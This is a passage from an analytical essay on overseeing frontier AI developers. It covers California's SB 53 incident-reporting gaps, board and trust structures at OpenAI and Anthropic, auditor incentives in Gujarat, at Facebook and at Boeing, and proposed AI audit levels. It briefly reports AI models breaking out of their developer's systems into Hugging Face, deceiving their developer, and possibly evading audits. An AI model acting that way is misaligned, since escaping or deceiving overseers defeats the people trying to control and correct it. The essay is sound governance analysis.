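Lawmakers introduced the gap in the incident definition late in the process to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Other late concessions dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

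### Calls for a wider law

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Just after the intrusion, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He said he had worked with Newsom to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, and that the work was not finished. This is a reasonable defence, because a vetoed bill has no force.

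By September he was more critical. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it could be triggered in several ways. This is his view of his own bill, which no official ever had to apply. But SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, so the state would not have depended on incident reports alone.

Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review doesn't have to cover what counts as an incident, although the legislature can amend that at any time. In September Newsom also ordered an expert panel to consider independent audits and a shutoff mechanism, without requiring either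 yet, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed widening SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned in a letter to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

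This proposal would also address weak monitoring by developers. The 15 days run from when a developer discovers an incident, so one that barely watches its test runs will have little to report. In OpenAI's case, more than two months passed between the first unauthorised messages and the discovery that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws with California's as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader reporting trigger than California's. Developers would have had to report a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul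 signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring much of it into line with California's, although developers would have only 72 hours to report. Illinois also requires incident reporting, but whether an escape without injuries counts depends on how its law defines an incident, so that definition needs the same clause-by-clause test.

### When companies decide whether the law covers them

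Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results online and notify candidates. But the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one will have to audit it. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, based on facts about its hiring process that outsiders cannot see.

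*Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, looked at the results about four months after the law took effect. The researchers trained 155 students to look for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to employers to catch anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

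The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool, might use one but have decided that the law does not apply, or might have an audit that it prefers to keep private. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

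The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. A better sample would give more accurate counts but not a rate of non-compliance, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them should have posted an audit.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment law, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet in a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

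Employers' incentives help explain this. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't break any city rule, but publishing one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. An employer may reasonably prefer risking a city fine to publishing. The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had decided against using them for New York City jobs.

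The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the responsible city department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

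The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and more careful reviews should catch more defective audits. But they will do less about an employer that has published nothing, because an official must first establish that the law applies to it. *Null Compliance* therefore proposes to define coverage by what the software does, which would be much easier to check from outside. Any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking would count, no matter how much weight the employer claims to give the result.

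SB 53 uses a firmer test for which companies it covers, but it leaves them similar discretion over which incidents to report. The developer is usually the first to know that a model has deceived it, and the first to judge whether the deception is serious enough to report. The public can also report incidents to the state, but would rarely know about one inside a company's test systems.

### The case for narrow coverage

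Legislators can have respectable reasons to keep a power narrow. Opponents of SB 53 argued in 2025 that it would make companies file needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and cope with a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. After the July intrusion, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. An office that receives thousands of trivial reports may well overlook the serious ones. Legislators also knew little in 2025 about how frontier models fail in practice, and a light law let them gather evidence before committing to strict rules.

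SB 53 already addresses much of the worry that disclosure would expose company secrets. Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law, and developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. A short confidential report also takes little effort to prepare.

Cost is a stronger objection to the monitoring that OpenAI now wants the law to require. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could be a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller rivals, though he said they may be necessary anyway. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the requirement only to large developers, as they did with safety frameworks.

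The argument for learning first supports narrow prohibitions much better than it supports narrow reporting duties. If developers have to report little except deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, legislators will learn mainly from disasters and miss most of the earlier warnings. In United States aviation, by contrast, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately if the flight control system fails, even if the aircraft lands safely. A comparable rule for AI could require a report whenever a model breaks out of its developer's systems and into someone else's. That rule would have covered the July intrusion without making every stolen password at an AI company reportable.

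### Signs that a power fails this check

Some warning signs are visible in the text of a statute, charter or company policy, and others only in how it came about or what has happened since:

- The duty begins only after someone has been hurt or a very large sum lost.
- The company decides whether the rule applies to it, using facts that nobody else can check.
- An exemption covers the setting where the danger arises. With AI, this could be training, testing or use inside the company, because a developer's most capable models are often ones it has not released.
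- The definition combines several conditions that must all hold, and at least one depends on a word like "material" or "substantial" that the company interprets first.
- The deadline runs from discovery, but nothing obliges the company to look.
- Late amendments narrowed the definition, and the scheduled reviews do not reach it.
- Nobody can name a past event that would have triggered the duty. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's reporting thresholds when it passed. That can be reasonable for a rule about rare disasters, but it also means that years without a report would tell the state very little about whether its developers are safe.

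## Check who can overrule or remove the overseer: AI company boards and trusts

A company's board of directors passes the coverage check because it can legally decide almost anything the company does. Boards tend to fail for other reasons. The directors may know too little to disagree with the executives, or executives, investors or staff may be able to overrule them or force them out when they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to guard against this with unusual structures in which people with no financial stake choose or direct the company's leaders. OpenAI's structure failed its first public test in 2023, and both companies have since changed their rules.

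### Why an uninformed board approves

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how much a board loses by knowing too little. Management looks for a project to propose, while the board decides how much effort to put into studying the options itself. The board's expected payoff is:

u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

- B is what the board gains from the project it would choose if it knew everything about the options.
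- E is the probability that the board learns enough to identify that project.
- e is the probability that management knows the options well enough to recommend one.
- α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the two sides' interests match. It is the share of B that the board can expect when management gets its own favourite project.
- g(E) is what the inquiry costs the board in time and effort. It rises more and more steeply as E approaches 1.

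With probability E, the board is informed, picks its favourite project and gets a payoff of B. If only management is informed, the board approves whatever management recommends, because this gives it αB on average, more than it would get by doing nothing or choosing blindly. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead and the payoff is zero.

Suppose B = 100, α = 0.5 and e = 0.9. The table compares a board that rarely informs itself with one that usually does.

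| | E = 0.2 | E = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Board is informed and decides | 20% | 80% |
| Board is uninformed and approves management's proposal | 72% | 18% |
| Neither is informed and nothing happens | 8% | 2% |
| Board's payoff before the cost of inquiry | 56 | 89 |

The board has the same legal rights in both columns, but management in effect decides 72 per cent of cases in the left-hand column and 18 per cent in the right-hand one. The example keeps e fixed for simplicity. In the full model, managers put less work into proposals when they expect the board to overrule them, so e would be lower in the right-hand column. That can't change the ranking, because a board with E = 0.8 would get 80 even if management knew nothing.

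The formula also explains why boards neglect to inform themselves. In this example, raising E by ten percentage points gains the board 5.5. If the two sides' interests matched much better, with α = 0.9, the same effort would gain it only 1.9. A board that trusts its executives therefore has little reason to check on them. That is fine if they deserve the trust, but the board may need to check to find out whether they do.

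Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that management's favourite project is never worse for the board than doing nothing, but releasing a dangerous AI system could be much worse. They note in a footnote that if one of the plausible projects would do harm, even an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules the harmful one out. Directors who understand little about an AI system can therefore still make the executives show that it is safe enough to release. But they shouldn't expect the executives to volunteer the evidence. In an extension of the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information, since it would help the superior overrule him.

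Overload, urgency and a need for several superiors to agree can all shift control towards management:

- **Overload.** Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm always overloads its superiors somewhat, because a boss too busy to interfere encourages initiative. That may suit a business, but it is a bad property in a safety overseer.
- **Urgency.** When a product will soon be obsolete, every day of study costs a large share of its value, so the superior settles for a cursory look. A board that first hears about a new AI model a week before the planned release will probably approve it.
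- **Several superiors.** Splitting authority can also have the opposite effect. If each superior has a veto and they want different things, intervention can become more likely, and each has more reason to study the matter instead of relying on the others.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary that held the investors' money. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

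When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. If she is right, the board had formal authority over decisions it heard about at the same time as the public. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. The firm also found that the old board had acted without a full inquiry.

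Altman was chief executive again within five days. TIME attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire them. The directors had also explained so little that few employees had reason to side with them.

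OpenAI's directors reversed Altman's dismissal because they could not run the company without its staff, not because anyone had legally overturned it. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model because no decision in it makes a subordinate worse off than leaving would. But OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, and they had somewhere else to go, which gave them something close to a veto over who ran it.

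The board's power had almost no lasting effect on who led OpenAI. It had some effect on other matters, since Altman returned without his board seat and did not regain it until March 2024. But Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to dismiss him, lost theirs. Fried and Reiter argue that the episode may even have made OpenAI less safe, because safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. These departures are harder to attribute to the board, as the best-known of the researchers stayed for months afterwards and may have had other reasons to leave.

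### The precedent at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company in which self-appointed directors could override investors for the sake of a mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors. The board could overrule Unilever to protect the brand and its "social mission".

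For about 20 years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered the licensee's sales inconsistent with the mission. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states divested from Unilever, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

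Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. That December the new parent company, Magnum, limited directors to nine years of service, which made the board's long-serving chair ineligible to stay. The directors' right to choose their own successors had protected them from ordinary dismissal, but not from a new eligibility rule, and it did not stop Unilever from handing over the disputed assets.

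Critics usually worry that such boards will do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, because their directors answer to nobody and lose no money if they are wrong. They cite Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as evidence that such directors can harm both investors and the mission. Two companies are a very small sample, and both cases involve open conflict. If the Ben & Jerry's directors won concessions from Unilever in private between 2000 and 2021, their power had an effect in those years that outsiders could not have seen.

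### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation appoints every director of the corporation and can veto major transactions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block any of the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security". On those matters, the corporation's directors must ignore investors' interests.

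The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring before it went ahead, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under the memorandum, the committee keeps its authority to demand safety measures, including a halt to a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has the right to attend the corporation's board meetings and see the safety information that its directors receive. This is an improvement on 2023, when the board's powers rested on OpenAI's own documents, because the company cannot now quietly drop the committee's powers without breaking its word to a state official.

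The committee's power is also easier to use. In 2023 the directors' main power was to dismiss the chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. Delaying one model is a much smaller step, similar to the steamboat inspector withholding a certificate. Staff could still revolt over a delay, but they would have less reason to.

The Foundation's directors are less independent than the structure suggests. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter reported that all but one of them also sat on the corporation's board. Altman was on both boards when the restructuring took effect. The overlap probably raises E, because the Foundation's directors hear what the corporation's directors hear. But people who have approved a business plan in one role may be reluctant to obstruct it in the other. Delaware's attorney general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not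 on the corporation's board, which is still few for a body that is supposed to overrule that board.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has changed any release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The public couldn't distinguish a committee that never objects from one whose objections the company always addresses before a formal vote.

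A power over releases alone would also not cover some of the danger, because a model can do harm during internal tests, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. The committee's wider power over safety and security should include such tests, if someone tells the committee about them in time.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's overseer is one step further from the company's decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock (Class T) that lets it choose some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms.

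The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and later three, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by Anthropic's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. TIME, which saw the company's charter, reported that the Trust would be able to elect a majority from November 2024.

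The board has since grown to seven seats. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops worked out who held them (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Ordinary shareholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

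The vacancy left the board split three and three, and the charter lets the chief executive break ties unless he has a conflict of interest. In October, the Trust had the right to a majority but did not have one, though it could have gained one by filling the seat. All four of the Trust's seats had been full for a few weeks at most, since Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The filing also describes a single new share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from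 Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share lapses once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The Trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board together, and ordinary investors have little say. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the Trust controls most board seats, and that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee, however, consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust elected.

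Trustees do not run the company. The filing explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article from shortly before the filing, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions on undisclosed terms. These accounts may be compatible. Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes this is to let the Trust's directors intervene. If trustees disagreed with an ordinary release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the release could easily happen first.

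The trustees are also busy. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. The fourth trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the fifth seat was empty in late October. Under the safety framework Anthropic had in 2025, the trustees received reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the company released it. These reports raise E, but the company writes them, and part-time trustees without technical staff would struggle to find what the reports leave out.

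### Is the Trust powerless?

AI Lab Watch, a project that scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, argued that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may be powerless. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large the supermajority had to be. This power could constrain the trustees even if stockholders never used it, because trustees who know about it may avoid decisions that would provoke stockholders. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic kept the details private because they would look bad.

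Anthropic's reassurances to investors gave this argument some support. After OpenAI's crisis, investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. TIME explains that one reason was that the directors the Trust elects still have legal duties to stockholders. An overseer that could never do what OpenAI's board did is less likely to wreck the company, but it is also less able to stop the company when it needs to.

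Others think an override would be very hard to carry out. Israel told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not contribute to a supermajority. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the charter, found that changing its provisions on the Trust also required the approval of 75 per cent of the board. On a board of five with three directors from the Trust, at least two of those three would have had to agree. By October 2026, according to loops, the charter had no provision for stockholders to override the Trust, and the Trust had to consent before anyone could convert its special share into ordinary stock. Any override provision would therefore have to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

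A power that others can override still gives its holder influence if overriding it would be politically damaging. The US Congress can override a president's veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, yet presidents often get bills changed by threatening a veto. Overriding the Trust would require assembling a large majority and then explaining to customers, regulators and employees why Anthropic was removing a safeguard it had advertised for years. The trustees can insist on anything their opponents would rather concede than fight over in public. This might include a delayed release or a more independent director, but probably not the dismissal of a popular chief executive.

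How freely the trustees can act depends on who can override them. Fried and Reiter, writing before the filing, describe a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of stockholders end the Trust and remove its directors. They approve of it because it should deter trustees from repeating what happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, this would be more awkward for the trustees than being overruled by outside investors, because the founders include the executives whom the Trust is supposed to oversee. Founders and staff acting together would also resemble the alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. But the founders would need the employees' support, and employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might side with the trustees.

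"Powerless" is probably too strong, since the Trust chose three of the six directors in office in October, including everyone on the safety committee. Its force is much less certain, because Anthropic's executives might have chosen the same three people. The best evidence of force would be a director whom the trustees elected or removed against the executives' wishes.

### Documents to ask for

A charter alone rarely answers these questions, because the important terms may be in a trust agreement, a committee's rules or a private contract between shareholders. Anyone judging a board or trust should ask for documents on five subjects.

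| Subject | Documents | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Charter, shareholder voting agreements, current list of overseers | Who fills each seat, whether executives propose the candidates, and what happens to votes while a seat is empty |
| Removal | Removal clauses, term limits, eligibility rules | Whether the people under oversight can remove an overseer, alone or with likely allies, and whether they need a reason |
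| Amendment | Trust agreement, committee charter, agreements with public authorities | The exact voting thresholds, who holds those votes now, and whether the overseer must consent |
| Budget | The overseer's budget and staff list | Who sets the budget, and whether the overseer can hire lawyers and technical experts without the company's permission |
| Access | Reporting rules, recent reports, meeting calendar | Whether the overseer can question staff directly, and whether it hears about a decision early enough to delay it |

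Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement and voting agreement, as loops has called on the company to do, would resolve most of the open questions there. Disclosing the exact size of the supermajority would be a good start. For OpenAI, the most useful record would be a list of the delays and changes that the Safety and Security Committee has requested and what the company did about each.

It also matters what the staff would lose if the overseer used its power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees were waiting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not have learned about this risk from their governing documents.

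## Check what the overseer can find out: audits and outside evaluators

Directors and regulators can rarely examine an AI model themselves, so they depend on people who can. An auditor is useful only if they see enough to find problems and have a reason to report them. A company can undermine both conditions if it chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides what the auditor sees.

### Why companies get lenient audits

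Suppose a factory pollutes more than the law allows and must hire an auditor every year. The owner can look for one who will report a legal level, so auditors known for strictness lose business. Measuring pollution also costs money, so an auditor who plans to make up the numbers can charge less than one who plans to measure.

A simple inequality describes the auditor's choice. Faking a pass is profitable if

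L + c > qD

- L is the business that an honest report would cost the auditor, from this client and from others who want leniency.
- c is the cost of taking real measurements.
- q is the probability that somebody catches the false report.
- D is what the auditor then loses, such as a licence.

Governments often respond to bad audits by raising D, but a harsh penalty has little effect if q is close to zero.

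In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor, who would visit three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them, even though the safeguards looked serious. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so evidently many auditors were skipping measurements.

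### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half into a treatment group. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the treated plants, the researchers changed four things over 2009 and 2010:

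1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

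Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of control plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the backchecks showed that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings in the control group falsely showed compliance.

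The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. It did not end them, since auditors working under it still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came mainly from better incentives rather than better auditors.

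Treated plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

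Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 per cent.

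This is stronger evidence than the steamboat estimates because the control group shows directly what would have happened without the reform. The measured S is for the reform, not for auditing in general, since the control plants were audited too. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Why the four changes cannot be separated

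Every treated plant got all the changes together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another, and the inequality helps show why.

Random assignment removes most of L, because an auditor no longer loses a client by writing a strict report. But it doesn't change c, so an assigned auditor could still skip the measurements and keep the savings. Backchecks raise q, but if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. A higher fee raises D by making certification more valuable, but an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

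Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at treated plants fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar rise in the control group. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise.

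*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the experiment's funder, recommended that the regulator adopt random assignment, backchecks and fixed payments together. Gujarat introduced random assignment in 2015. A government that copied only one of the changes might see much less improvement than the experiment did, and nobody knows how much less.

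### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued an order settling charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The order required Facebook to have an independent professional assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, but the FTC had to approve the choice. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

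PwC examined a statement by Facebook's management about the company's privacy controls, using criteria that management had set out. Its report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the controls were working effectively. But in December 2015, Facebook had learned that the developer of a quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the leak affected up to 87 million people.

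PwC did find some problems. Its first assessment, in 2013, found only limited evidence that Facebook checked what phone makers did with the user data it shared with them. The FTC received that assessment, but the finding was missing from the public version and emerged only in November 2018, through Senator Ron Wyden. The FTC therefore had the finding for five years without any visible result.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The new order lets the FTC remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. In 2023 the FTC reported that the assessor working under these rules, whom Facebook still paid, had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The comparison is loose, because the assessor and the period both differed, but it suggests that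 better access and a more secure position can help an assessor find problems even when the company pays.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

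The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight control software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the problem in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees in this role who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

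The FAA had good reason to delegate, because it has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and Boeing's engineers knew the design best. Congress kept the system when it reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, but it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and banned managers from interfering with it. Before the reform, L in the inequality was a promotion or a job for these employees.

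### What different kinds of AI audit can detect

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for AI developers and cites the 737 MAX as a warning against self-certification. Its more than 40 authors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have an interest in the proposal because they would probably carry out some of the audits.

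They describe how, as of December 2025, outside evaluation was weak. Most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. Developers chose whether to take part, and the public rarely saw the terms of their confidential contracts with evaluators. A test usually covered one model at one moment. Developers' reports on new models sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

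Such a test can mislead people about the company even if it describes the model accurately. A developer has many models, including unreleased ones with fewer safeguards. It may also change a released model's tools or filters the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

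| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents and key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, decision records and staff from across the company | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
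| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, and major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began soon. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The levels are useful because "independently audited" could describe any level in the table. PwC's work for Facebook probably resembled AAL-1, since PwC took so much of the company's account on trust.

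### How access widened in 2026

Outside evaluation of AI has changed quickly. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company also gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report.

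METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

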